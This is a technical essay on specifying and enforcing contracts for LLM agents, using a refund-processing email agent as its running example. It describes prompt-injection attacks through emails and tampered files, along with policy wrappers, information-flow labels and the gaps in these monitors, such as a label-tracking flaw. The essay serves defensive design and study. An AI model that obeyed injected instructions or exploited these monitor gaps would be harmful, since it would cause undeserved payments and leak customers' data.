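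Developers write each clause in a text file as a field, an operator and a value. For the refund reader, a hard governance constraint could require that the amount not exceed the remaining refundable sum. Clauses about form and membership fit this format equally well. Clauses about the sequence of actions fit less easily, because the checker evaluates each clause against the current state and action. A clause can require a look-up before a refund only if another program records in the state which orders the reader has looked up.

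The notation can also express clauses about content, but code alone cannot decide them. One of Bhardwaj's examples requires a tone score of at least 0.7. Code can check the score against that threshold exactly, but a separate program has to estimate the score, and Bhardwaj lists this dependence as a limitation. In a benchmark of 200 scripted traces, the checker found every violation, but the scripts already contained the answers, for instance in a field stating whether personal data had appeared. The result shows that the checker reads such fields correctly, but not whether any program can fill them in correctly. In tests with live models, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged all twelve clauses of a contract for a financial adviser. This judge is itself a language-model component, so somebody has to measure its error rate too.

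In these live tests, agents given the contract's rules committed an average of 6.15 soft violations per session, compared with 0.10 for agents without them. Bhardwaj concludes that the contract exposed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but also reports that the same evaluator applied the same clauses to both groups, so violations that were already occurring should have appeared in both counts. The experiment does not show whether the rules changed the agents' behaviour or the way the judge scored it. Such scores also depend on how strict the contract is. Removing all the soft clauses raised GPT-5.2's overall reliability score from 0.949 to 0.975, because there were fewer clauses to break.

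The format allows few assumptions about the environment after the first step. Because preconditions apply only to the starting state, the shop can require that the customer has logged in, but it cannot assume that the look-up tool will return correct prices during the run. It could write this as an invariant instead, since the state includes what the agent observes. A false price would then count as a breach by the reader, and the contract would no longer divide blame between the reader and its environment, as assumptions do. For chains of agents, Bhardwaj requires that the first agent's final state and a condition on the handover together imply the second agent's preconditions. This rule covers only what one agent passes to the next at the moment of handover.

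### A format for budgets

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, start from a different problem, citing a report of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days in a system that ran up a $47,000 bill. Their contract has seven parts: an input specification, an output specification, permitted skills, resource limits, a time limit, success criteria, and conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

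Code can check most of these clauses, but not the ones about quality. In one of Ye and Tan's examples, an agent that reviews code must correctly identify 80% of the issues. Checking this requires a complete list of the issues, which is what the agent is supposed to produce.

The success criteria are weighted conditions, and the agent succeeds when the weights of the conditions it meets add up to at least a threshold. Suppose the refund reader's criteria give a weight of 0.5 to the right amount, 0.3 to the right order and 0.2 to finishing within a minute, with a threshold of 0.7. It can then succeed by refunding the right amount on the wrong order within a minute. If the weights add up to 1 and the threshold is θ, a condition is necessary for success only if its weight is greater than 1 − θ.

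What the format adds to Bhardwaj's is a rule for delegation. An agent with a budget B can issue contracts to n other agents, but their budgets must satisfy:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

A shop with a daily budget of 100,000 tokens could keep 10,000 in reserve and give 30,000 to each of three refund readers. When a reader finishes, its unused tokens would return to a common pool. A reader that delegated part of its work could hand out no more than its own 30,000.

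Ye and Tan tested the rule with a chain of three agents on 50 research topics, and the delegated budgets never broke it. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program stopped it. The rule limits the budgets that agents hand out, but a program learns how many tokens a call has used only after the call returns. If the program stops each agent as soon as it reaches its budget, and agent j can use at most mⱼ tokens in one call, total use stays below B + m₁ + … + mₙ, which may be well above B. To keep the total within B, the program has to cap the size of each call and refuse any call that could use more than the agent has left.

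Tight limits may also reduce the number of correct answers. In another test, a coding agent and a reviewing agent worked together on 70 programming problems. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, they used 90% fewer tokens than with only a six-round limit, but they solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%. A difference of that size could be due to chance in a test of only 70 problems.

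The input specification describes the data an agent receives, such as a request number that must be positive. It has no clause for who wrote the input or whether later tool results are true. A contract can end as fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled, and none of these outcomes means that the environment broke its side. If a faulty look-up tool makes the refund reader retry until its tokens run out, the contract ends as violated, just as it would if the reader had wasted them.

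Some formats contain even less. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines an agent's contract as the name of its role, the documents it needs and the documents it must produce. Such a contract can require that a plan exists before the coding agent starts, but it sets no condition on the plan's quality.

### A contract for the refund reader

Xiao and colleagues do allow assumptions about the whole run. Their format separates conditions that the agent determines from conditions that the environment determines, such as tool results, user input and permissions. But it covers only what a program can read from the agent's interface with its tools. When they turned customer-service policies into contracts, they left out the rules that needed facts from the company's database. The contract below also includes clauses that no program can decide. A1 to A5 are assumptions and G1 to G7 are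 guarantees. The last column lists the assumptions that each guarantee needs.

| | Clause | Decidable by | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The model version, prompt and sampling settings are the ones the shop tested | Code, if the provider's version label is reliable | |
| A2 | The email has at most 2,000 words | Code | |
| A3 | No part of the email is an attempt to make the model depart from the shop's instructions | Human judgement | |
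| A4 | The look-up tool returns the correct price and refunded total | Code, by comparison with the card company's records | |
| A5 | Incoming emails resemble the tested ones closely enough for the test results to apply | Nothing known | |
| G1 | Every record has exactly two fields, an order number and a positive amount in euros and cents | Code | None |
| G2 | The reader calls only its three tools | Code | None |
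| G3 | The reader submits at most one record per email, and only after looking up the same order | Code | None |
| G4 | The order exists, and the amount is no more than what remains refundable after subtracting earlier records that await payment | Code | A4 |
| G5 | Within 60 seconds and 20,000 tokens, the reader either submits a record or hands the email to an employee | Code | None |
| G6 | The order in the record is the one the customer is writing about | Sampling | A1–A5 |
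| G7 | The amount is what the customer is due under the shop's refund policy | Human judgement | A1–A5 |

In the simpler contract used so far, the reader assumed that every email named an existing order. It no longer needs that assumption because it can pass emails that don't to an employee. The simpler contract also depended on A4, but did not state it.

A reader that hands every email to an employee meets all seven guarantees. If the shop wants the reader to save work, it must add a clause such as "the reader hands over at most a fifth of the emails". A single email cannot break that clause, and what customers write partly determines whether the reader can keep it.

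The last column matters because of vacuous guarantees. If every guarantee depended on all five assumptions, one email with a hidden instruction would break A3 and release the reader from the refund limit as well. The shop can avoid this by treating the table as several contracts for the same component. By the rule for combining such contracts, the result assumes nothing, since some of the guarantees need no assumption, and its guarantee is:

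G1 ∩ G2 ∩ G3 ∩ G5 ∩ (G4 ∪ ¬A4) ∩ ((G6 ∩ G7) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ A2 ∩ A3 ∩ A4 ∩ A5))

If the reader meets this contract and the look-up tool works, an email that tricks the model can still cause an undeserved refund, but the refund can't exceed what remains refundable on the order.

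## The view that code around the model should enforce the contract

The refund reader can meet most of this contract even if its model ignores instructions. The shop can put a program, called the wrapper, between the model and its three tools to check every action before it takes effect. The model may still propose a €3,000 refund on an €80 order, but the wrapper blocks the record before it reaches the payment component. Supporters of this approach conclude that nobody has to trust the model.

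*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, treats the agent as "an untrusted input/output component that may attempt arbitrary actions" and places all enforcement outside it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) hypothesizes that such enforcement works equally well no matter how easily an attacker can manipulate the model.

The argument follows from the definition of a contract over traces. Draw the component's boundary around the model and the wrapper together, and let W be the set of all traces that the wrapper could let through. Every trace of the combined component lies in W, whatever the model proposes. The combined component therefore meets its contract if:

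W ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

Whether this condition holds depends only on the wrapper, which is ordinary code, so the tiny probability that the model assigns to a €3 million record no longer matters. The rules for composition and refinement therefore apply to the wrapped component.

### Three strengths of enforcement

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* ranks its three strengths of enforcement by what it takes to break a clause. A prompt-only clause fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction hidden in its input. A code-checked clause fails only if the check has a bug, and a capability-bound clause cannot fail.

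To enforce its refund limit, the shop could write "never refund more than remains refundable" in the prompt, or have a program compare the amount with the limit. It could also replace the refund tool with one that accepts only an order number and always refunds the whole remaining sum. The model could not make this tool overpay, but the shop could no longer give partial refunds. Ye and Tan similarly distinguish soft enforcement of budgets, which tells an agent how much it has left, from hard enforcement, which stops it between calls.

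*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) compares enforcing rules through prompts with enforcing them in code, using the same model and the same rules. When the rules were only in the prompt, some answers still contained forbidden recommendations or leaked internal records. A built-in code check blocked every violation. An external filter did too, but only by also refusing many acceptable answers. The built-in check avoided these refusals because it could replace a bad answer with one that ordinary code had composed.

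### Output that has to fit a schema

For clauses about form, a program can act before the model has finished its answer. At each step, a language model gives a probability p(t) to every token t in its vocabulary, and a program draws one of them. In constrained generation, another program keeps track of the text so far and works out the set V of tokens that could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

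p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), for t in V, where the sum runs over every s in V

If the refund reader has just written the name of the amount field, V contains digits but no letters, so the reader cannot continue with "about thirty euros". Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* describes using this method to guarantee responses that fit the developer's schema.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested the method on 14 tasks with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The constraints raised the share of answers that fitted the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. They also improved some content by making two models write the prices on a receipt as correct numbers instead of text such as "$4.98".

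Other errors remained. One task required searching the web and sending an email, but the smallest model only searched. Its answer was still valid because the schema required at least one tool call, not both. Another model called the email tool, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid schema can also harm small models' reasoning, because they may need to write down intermediate steps that the schema has no room for. Developers could reduce this risk by letting the model reason in free text first and constraining only the final record.

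### When an answer fails its check

Programs can test other conditions once the answer is complete, but then they need a way to handle failures. Leoveanu-Condrei puts a contract layer around each call to a model. The layer checks the types and preconditions of the input, calls the model, and checks the answer's type and postconditions. If a check on the answer fails, the layer adds the error message to the prompt and calls the model again, up to a set number of times. Error messages from earlier attempts stay in the prompt so that the model does not repeat its mistakes.

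If each attempt passes with probability q, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 0.9 and k = 3, all three attempts fail on one call in a thousand. In practice the attempts are not independent, since an email that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again.

Whether the layer enforces anything depends on what happens to the remaining calls. Leoveanu-Condrei's design always runs the component's own code at the end, whether or not the contract held. Developers can make that code return a safe default, such as handing the email to an employee. But they can also let it return the model's raw answer, so a €300 record that has failed every check could still reach the payment component. Leoveanu-Condrei chose this design so that a failed contract never stops the system, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. The semantic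 checks can also depend on a model, and the layer has no formal proof yet.

### From a policy to an automaton

A wrapper must record the trace to enforce clauses about the order of actions. ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, enforces such clauses with assume-guarantee contracts. The contracts are built from predicates, which a program can check using the current tool call and its record of the session. Call(T) is true if the agent calls tool T, and OutHas(T, p) is true if the result of T matches the pattern p. Other predicates compare a number with a limit. Num(T, f) is the value of field f in a call to T, and Cnt(T) is the number of calls to T so far.

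The operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" combine predicates into conditions on a whole trace. They come from a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. Each contract has one formula for its assumption and another for its guarantee. The assumption may use only predicates that the environment determines.

In Xiao and colleagues' main example, the agent must get approval before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. The contract assumes nothing, and its guarantee has two parts:

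not Call(refund) until Call(approve)

always (if Call(refund), then Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42)

In this logic, "until" also requires that the approval does happen. ContrAgent treats each formula as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one event at a time. Three states are enough for this guarantee:

| Current state | After an approval | After a refund of up to $42 | After a refund above $42 | If the session ends |
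|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Broken | Broken | Guarantee not met |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Broken | Guarantee met |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Guarantee not met |

Suppose the agent gets approval and then proposes a $50 refund. Call(refund) is true, but the amount is above 42, so the automaton would move from "approved" to "broken", which no later event could undo. ContrAgent detects this before the refund tool runs, blocks the call, and removes it from the monitored trace, which returns the automaton to "approved". The agent receives a message that identifies the contract and explains the problem, and it can then propose $42 instead. This contract would still allow two $42 refunds. The shop would need another clause, such as Cnt(refund) ≤ 1, to prevent the second.

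To save time, ContrAgent rewrites the formula after each event into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, instead of building the whole automaton. The time each check takes therefore does not grow with the length of the session. ContrAgent reports a violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", which can happen some time after the violation became unavoidable.

A language model can help write the contracts, but no model takes part in checking them. The language model drafts formulas from a policy document, and a fixed program links them to the available predicates. ContrAgent then translates each formula back into plain language for a person to review.

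### A failed environment or a failed agent

At any point in a session, each contract has one of three values:

| Value | During the session | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL | The guarantee has failed for good, but the assumption has not | The assumption held and the guarantee did not |
| ACTIVE | Neither has failed for good | Both held |
| IDLE | The assumption has failed for good | The assumption did not hold |

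A contract is IDLE when its guarantee is vacuous. The values are ordered FAIL < ACTIVE < IDLE, and ContrAgent reports the highest and lowest values among all the contracts. If the highest is IDLE, the environment has broken at least one assumption. If the lowest is FAIL, the agent has broken at least one guarantee.

Suppose one contract assumes that the look-up tool returns the order the agent asked for, and another sets the $42 limit and assumes nothing. If the tool returns the wrong order, the first contract becomes IDLE and the report attributes the fault to the environment. If the agent proposes $50, the second becomes FAIL and the report attributes the fault to the agent. If both happen in a recorded session, the report shows both. This attribution works only for faults that a predicate can recognise.

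ContrAgent can also withhold a bad tool result from the agent, although this does not undo anything the tool has already done.

The final value, like the plain contract over traces, can excuse a violation that came before the environment failed. If a single contract contains both the assumption about the look-up tool and the $42 limit, and the tool returns the wrong order after a $50 refund, the final value is IDLE. During a live session, ContrAgent would have blocked the refund before it ran.

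### Forbidden acts and required acts

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a wrapper that has to decide on each action before it happens. The wrapper must stop every violation and never interfere with a trace that breaks no rule. Ray proves that it can do this only for safety properties, which can be broken only at a definite moment, and only if it has enough memory to recognise the violations.

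Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the wrapper cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the money may be gone without the agent ever confirming it, but blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that would have confirmed. The wrapper could hold the payment until the agent has written the confirmation, but that won't work if the confirmation must quote a reference number that only the payment produces.

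If a contract requires a certain tool call as the agent's next action, ContrAgent blocks every other action. If the call only has to happen eventually, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session. The model can still answer every reminder with more text and never make the call, in which case ContrAgent records FAIL.

A wrapper can perform a required act itself if the act needs nothing from the model. It can keep the refund reader within the token limit and the 60 seconds of clause G5 by limiting the size of each model call and handing over any email still open after 55 seconds. It cannot write a correct refund record, because the shop needs the model for that.

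A wrapper that blocks everything satisfies every safety clause, so tests of enforcement have to measure how much useful work the wrapper lets through as well as how many violations it stops.

### How the contracts performed

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including banking and healthcare. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

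| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given to the agent | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the second model both prevented most forbidden actions, but they also made the agent refuse or fail many permitted tasks. The problem grew with the number of rules. The prompted agent succeeded on 87% of tasks with one or two rules, but on only 18% of tasks with ten or more. ContrAgent's success rate was at least 77% in every group. Its largest loss was in healthcare, where success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after being blocked.

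Switching to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reduced safety with the prompt alone from 94% to 45%. With ContrAgent, safety stayed at 98%, while success fell from 90% to 68%. This fits the argument for wrappers, since with ContrAgent the weaker model completed less work but hardly changed which forbidden actions got through.

The comparison favours contracts because Xiao and colleagues built them from the same published procedures that the benchmark uses to define correct behaviour. The test therefore shows how well enforcement works when somebody already has the right rules in precise form. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow a long prompt more reliably. Xiao and Liu work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source runtime.

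Even with the benchmark's own rules, the contracts caught only 75% of the 5,435 recorded traces with forbidden actions that the researchers replayed. Correcting the predicate that mattered most raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the missed traces broke rules that the contracts did not cover. The contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe traces for 19 of the 23 models.

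ContrAgent can also grade finished sessions. R-Judge is a set of 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. Contracts based on its list of risk types flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. The combined score of 91.8% was above GPT-4o's 74.4% and slightly above the human baseline of about 89%, but another system that used a language model as judge scored higher. The contracts missed cases that depended on what a text meant.

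The results on τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, show why violation counts need careful interpretation. In each of three domains, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks correctly on all four attempts. When attempts that broke a rule also counted as failures, its score was 0% in every domain. Nearly all of this drop came from one rule in the policies, which forbids sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97–99% of its otherwise successful sessions. Without that rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. Other models broke rules with clearer consequences. For example, in the telecom domain, o4-mini often acted before checking how much data the customer had used.

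The effect of enforcement on task completion varies widely with the task and the rules. *NOMOS* (2026), whose system turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reports that the completion rate fell by 5 percentage points for travel bookings and by 76 points for tasks in Slack. It also reports that rules written by a language model need checking themselves, because up to 14.3% of attacks in one set of tasks succeeded without one particular check on the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case in which blocking an action increased the number of completed tasks, because the action would have silently corrupted data that the agent needed later.

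### Proofs about the surrounding program

If safety depends on the wrapper, it makes sense to prove the wrapper correct. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent submits a mathematical proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, using the contract and a description of what each tool does. It runs the call only if a small proof checker accepts the proof.

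In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, must choose hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. If an email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent cannot prove that the recipient is the consulate, so the call to send it does not run. The agent can divide the budget between payments in any way, as long as it proves for each one that the total stays within €2,000. If the agent has not finished after 30 days, the Airlock itself returns the family's €300 deposit.

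The hotel ratings come from a language model that both sides accept in advance, and the contract treats those ratings as true. An accepted proof therefore guarantees only that the hotel's recorded rating is 7, and the hotel could still be bad. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every agent, including a malicious one, but state that this does not verify the model. The family still has to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools.

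Other clauses concern where information came from. If the refund tool accepted a card number, a schema check would pass one from an attacker's email as well as one from the shop's database. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which values carry labels such as "untrusted" and "secret". A value inherits the labels of everything that influenced it, so a model's reply carries the labels of the whole conversation. A payment tool can then refuse any card number labelled "untrusted".

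Their main theorem covers two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs. If both runs always finish, every output without the "untrusted" label has the same probability distribution in both. If they may fail to finish, the two distributions can differ by at most the average probability of not finishing. The theorem holds for every program in the language and every model because it assumes nothing about the model's replies, which may themselves be programs for the agent to run. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and the interpreter they proved correct is the one that calls the model.

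Such proofs are useful because wrappers can contain subtle bugs. Garby and colleagues describe one in CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks labels. In simplified form, a program starts with a public variable set to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. Its value still reveals that the customer is rich, and the agent may email it to anyone.

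Many tasks need untrusted text to influence an action. The correct refund, for instance, depends on the customer's email. LLMbda therefore has an instruction that removes the "untrusted" label. Garby and colleagues call this endorsement. If a program endorses only a choice from n fixed categories, an attacker can control at most log₂ n bits of the result. Endorsing free text gives the attacker more influence. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Without endorsement the attack failed, but the agent also failed at some legitimate tasks. When there was no attack, one model completed 30 of 48 tasks without endorsement, compared with 36 with it.

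### Wrappers for several agents

Separate wrappers can be too strict when agents need to coordinate. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent's wrapper allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both wrappers must forbid 1, and the agents can never reach (1, 0), even if it is the best result. But if the second agent's contract requires it to always choose 0, the first agent's wrapper can safely allow 1.

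The obligations may depend on each other in a circle, so Adalat and colleagues check them all together. They confirm that the obligations jointly imply the safety rule for the whole system, then remove every system state in which an agent has broken its obligation. They keep a remaining state only if the wrappers can offer each agent at least one action so that every combination of the offered actions leads to a state that also remains. They repeat this check until no more states are removed. If the starting state remains, the wrappers can keep the system safe without communicating, because every combination of actions they allow leads to a remaining state.

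In one of the six test environments, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back. A wrapper that cannot assume the other two will stay on their plates has to keep the runner out of the doorways altogether. If contracts oblige them to stay, the runner can cross.

These agents learned by trial and error in simple simulated worlds and did not use language models. The method needs a finite model of the environment that includes every possible next state. Two coding agents could perhaps use it for rules about who may lock or edit a file, since a file has few relevant states, but nobody has such a model of what customers might write in an email.

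### What code can enforce for the refund reader

For the refund reader, code can enforce the first five guarantees and only limit the damage from breaking the other two:

| Guarantee | Enforcement | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| G1: form of the record | Constrained generation, or a check of each record | The program that applies the schema |
| G2: only three tools | No access to any other tool | The absence of another route, such as a general command line |
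| G3: one record per email, after a look-up | An automaton that remembers earlier calls | The wrapper seeing every call |
| G4: refund limit | Comparison with the order and any waiting records | Correct data from the look-up tool (A4) |
| G5: time and token limits | A cap on each call and automatic hand-over | The clock and the hand-over tool |
| G6: right order | Only a check that the order belongs to the customer | The model, if the customer has several orders |
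| G7: right amount | Only the limit in G4 | The model, for any amount below the limit |

The shop has shown that the first five guarantees in the table hold for the model and the wrapper together. The model itself may still propose a €3,000 refund for every email it reads. If a developer connects the same model directly to the payment component, for instance to test a new feature, the shop can no longer rely on any of the five guarantees. But it can replace the model without checking these five again, as long as the wrapper stays the same. It has to test each new model for G6 and G7, because a wrong refund of €30 on an €80 order passes every check in the table.

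## The view that a contract should state a measured probability

Whether a €30 refund is correct depends only on whether the model read the email correctly. For such cases, supporters of measured contracts want the shop to state how often the reader gets the answer right, and to test the reader until the evidence supports that figure. They argue that a model that samples its answers gives some probability to a wrong record, so nobody can truthfully promise that the reader will always record the right order (G6) or the right amount (G7). A promise that the reader will be right at least 99% of the time may be true, and the shop can plan around it.

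Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, add that sensor noise and incomplete observation would make an agent's surroundings uncertain even if its model were perfectly predictable. They call yes-or-no certification of a whole agent ill-defined. That claim is too strong, because a wrapped component can meet a yes-or-no contract, and they prefer such guarantees where they are achievable. The shop can therefore enforce G1 to G5 in code and measure G6 and G7.

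### Two meanings of "with probability p"

The clause "the reader records the right order with probability 0.99" can mean two different things. Let A be the set of emails that the assumption allows, and let s(x) be the probability that the reader gets email x right, given the model's random draws. Let D(x) be the probability that the next email is x. The clause could then be either of these:

- **Per-input guarantee:** s(x) ≥ p for every x in A.
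- **Average guarantee:** Σ D(x) s(x) ≥ p, where the sum runs over every x in A.

Suppose 99% of emails mention one order, and the reader gets each such email right with probability 0.999. The other 1% mention two orders, and the reader gets each of those emails right with probability 0.1. The average probability of a right answer is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.99. The average guarantee therefore holds with p = 0.99, but the per-input guarantee holds only with p = 0.1. A customer who gets a wrong answer about two orders and writes again will probably get another wrong answer.

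A per-input guarantee implies the average guarantee for every possible mix of emails in A, but an average guarantee for one mix implies very little about any particular email. If an email makes up less than 1% of the mix, the reader could fail on it every time and still average 0.99.

An average guarantee of 0.99 is often enough for planning, since a shop that receives 10,000 emails a month can expect at most about 100 wrong orders. It is not enough against fraud, because a fraudster chooses the email and may find a wording that works nine times in ten. A per-input guarantee of 0.99 would limit every wording to at most one success in a hundred attempts on average.

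Ordinary testing supports the average guarantee. The shop draws emails from D, runs the reader once on each, and counts the correct records. A single run gives almost no information about s(x) for a particular email. To estimate s(x), the shop would have to run the reader on the same email many times, and it could never do so for every email in A. Testing can refute a per-input guarantee, since one allowed email on which the reader fails in 40 runs out of 100 is strong evidence against p = 0.99. But if testers search for such an email and find none, one may still exist.

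The two guarantees differ even without sampling. If the reader always gave the same answer to the same email, s(x) would be 0 or 1 for every x. The per-input guarantee would then hold with certainty or fail completely, while the average guarantee could still hold with p = 0.99 if the reader got 99% of emails right. The contract for a deterministic model therefore still needs a probability, because it is uncertain which email will come next.

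### Contracts with random inputs

Probabilistic contracts are older than language-model agents. In *Probabilistic contracts* (2011), Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay extended assume-guarantee contracts to systems with random behaviour so that engineers could state how reliable or available a component must be. They also showed how to reduce the checks for satisfaction and refinement to standard verification problems.

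Two of them had set out the basic definition earlier. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, had aircraft and car makers in mind, which buy whole subsystems from suppliers and often discover errors only when they put the parts together. Their contract adds two things to an ordinary one: a list of the inputs that are random, and a probability distribution P over the histories of those inputs. The contract gives no probabilities for the other inputs, so the component has to cope with whatever they turn out to be. With G in full form, a component M satisfies the contract with level β if:

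P(all traces of M that contain the random history ω lie in G) ≥ β

A manufacturer can then ask a supplier for a component that keeps its guarantee in 90% of cases. Because the distribution is part of the contract, both sides know which cases the 90% refers to.

For the refund reader, the shop could list both the emails and the model's random draws as random inputs. The guarantee would then be an average over those inputs, and it would have to hold for any behavior of the remaining inputs, such as the look-up tool's delays.

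If the shop lists only the model's draws and leaves the emails open, the definition becomes stricter than a per-input guarantee. Suppose there are 1,000 possible emails and 1,000 equally likely draws, and each draw makes the reader fail on exactly one email, different for each draw. The reader succeeds on each email with probability 0.999, but no draw gives the right answer to all 1,000 emails, so the highest level the reader satisfies is 0. The definition in effect allows the choice of email to depend on the model's draw.

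*Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* describes a related theory that puts the randomness inside the component, where probabilistic transitions can represent internal choices. This is closer to how a language model samples its answers. In either theory, engineers can calculate probabilities if they have a formal description of the component. The shop has no usable formal description of its model, so it has to estimate the probability from tests.

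### Promises that leave room for recovery

The probabilistic version of Bhardwaj's agent contracts covers a whole session and treats hard and soft clauses differently. Let H(t) be the share of hard clauses that hold at turn t of a session with T turns, and S(t) the share of soft clauses that hold. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if two conditions hold whenever the session starts in a state that meets the preconditions:

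- With probability at least p, H(t) = 1 at every turn.
- With probability at least p, every turn t with S(t) < 1 − δ has a turn t′ with S(t′) ≥ 1 − δ, where t < t′ ≤ t + k and t′ ≤ T.

δ is a tolerance, the share of soft clauses that the agent may break at once without having to recover. Bensalem and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a confidence level. k is the number of turns within which the agent must recover after it exceeds that tolerance.

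Suppose the shop turns its refund reader into a chat agent with several hard clauses, such as never revealing another customer's address, and five soft clauses about tone and clarity. It sets δ = 0.2 and k = 2. The agent may then break one soft clause at a time, because S(t) must be at least 0.8. One session of ten turns might go like this:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
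| Soft clauses broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| S(t) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Turn 2 is within the tolerance. Turns 4 and 5 fall outside it, but the agent recovers at turn 6, the last turn allowed for recovery from turn 4. It also recovers at turn 10 from the lapse at turn 9. The session therefore meets the soft condition, and it meets the hard condition if the agent broke no hard clause at any turn.

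If the agent had broken two soft clauses at turn 6, the session would have failed, even with perfect behaviour from turn 7 onwards. It would also have failed if the agent had broken two at turn 10, because no turns would have been left to recover.

The number k limits how long each lapse lasts but not how many there are. An agent that exceeds the tolerance at turns 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 meets the soft condition, although it misbehaves for most of the session. A shop that wants to limit the total would need another clause.

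The probability p applies to a whole session, not to each turn. With p = 0.95, each condition may fail in one session in 20, so both together may hold in only 90% of sessions. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical agents and that 0.90 may be enough for advisory ones.

Long sessions make a high p hard to reach. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each turn, independently of the other turns, it gets through 100 turns without a violation only 37% of the time. Bhardwaj calculates that if a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations, at least 95% of such sessions will contain no unrepaired violation. Recovery helps only with soft clauses. For hard clauses the figure is still 37%, because a violation counts even if it is later repaired.

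Unlike Delahaye and Caillaud's contracts, this definition does not specify a distribution for what users write. Two teams could therefore agree on p = 0.99 while one means a guarantee for each input and the other means an average over inputs.

### What the tests of these contracts measured

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with agents that gave financial advice. Only the first experiment, which had 420 sessions of six turns each, used all seven models. Each model did ten tasks three times with the contract's rules in its prompt and three times without.

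With the rules, the models' hard compliance ranged from 88% to 100%. These figures are averages of H(t), the share of hard clauses that held, not estimates of p. For example, Mistral Large 3 scored 88.2% and committed 4.23 hard violations per session on average, which fits six hard clauses checked on each of six turns. If those violations were spread evenly, every session contained at least four and p was 0. If they were concentrated in as few sessions as possible, p was about 0.88. The reported compliance is therefore the highest value p could have had in these sessions.

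Bhardwaj's experiment reports effect sizes for soft violations from 6.7 to 33.8, measured with Cohen's d. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups, and a value of 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

The large d comes mostly from the near-zero counts for the agents without the rules. If those counts are low because nothing was monitoring the agents, as Bhardwaj argues, then violations by those agents could not be recorded, and d mainly measures whether a detector was switched on. If the evaluator worked equally well on both groups, the agents with the rules did worse. In either case, the large d is not evidence that the agents with the rules behaved better.

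The counts were also suspiciously regular. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations with the contract and none without it, for a d of 33.82. Twenty-eight sessions with six violations and two with seven would produce these figures. One violation per turn across ten different tasks seems more likely to come from the scoring than from the advice.

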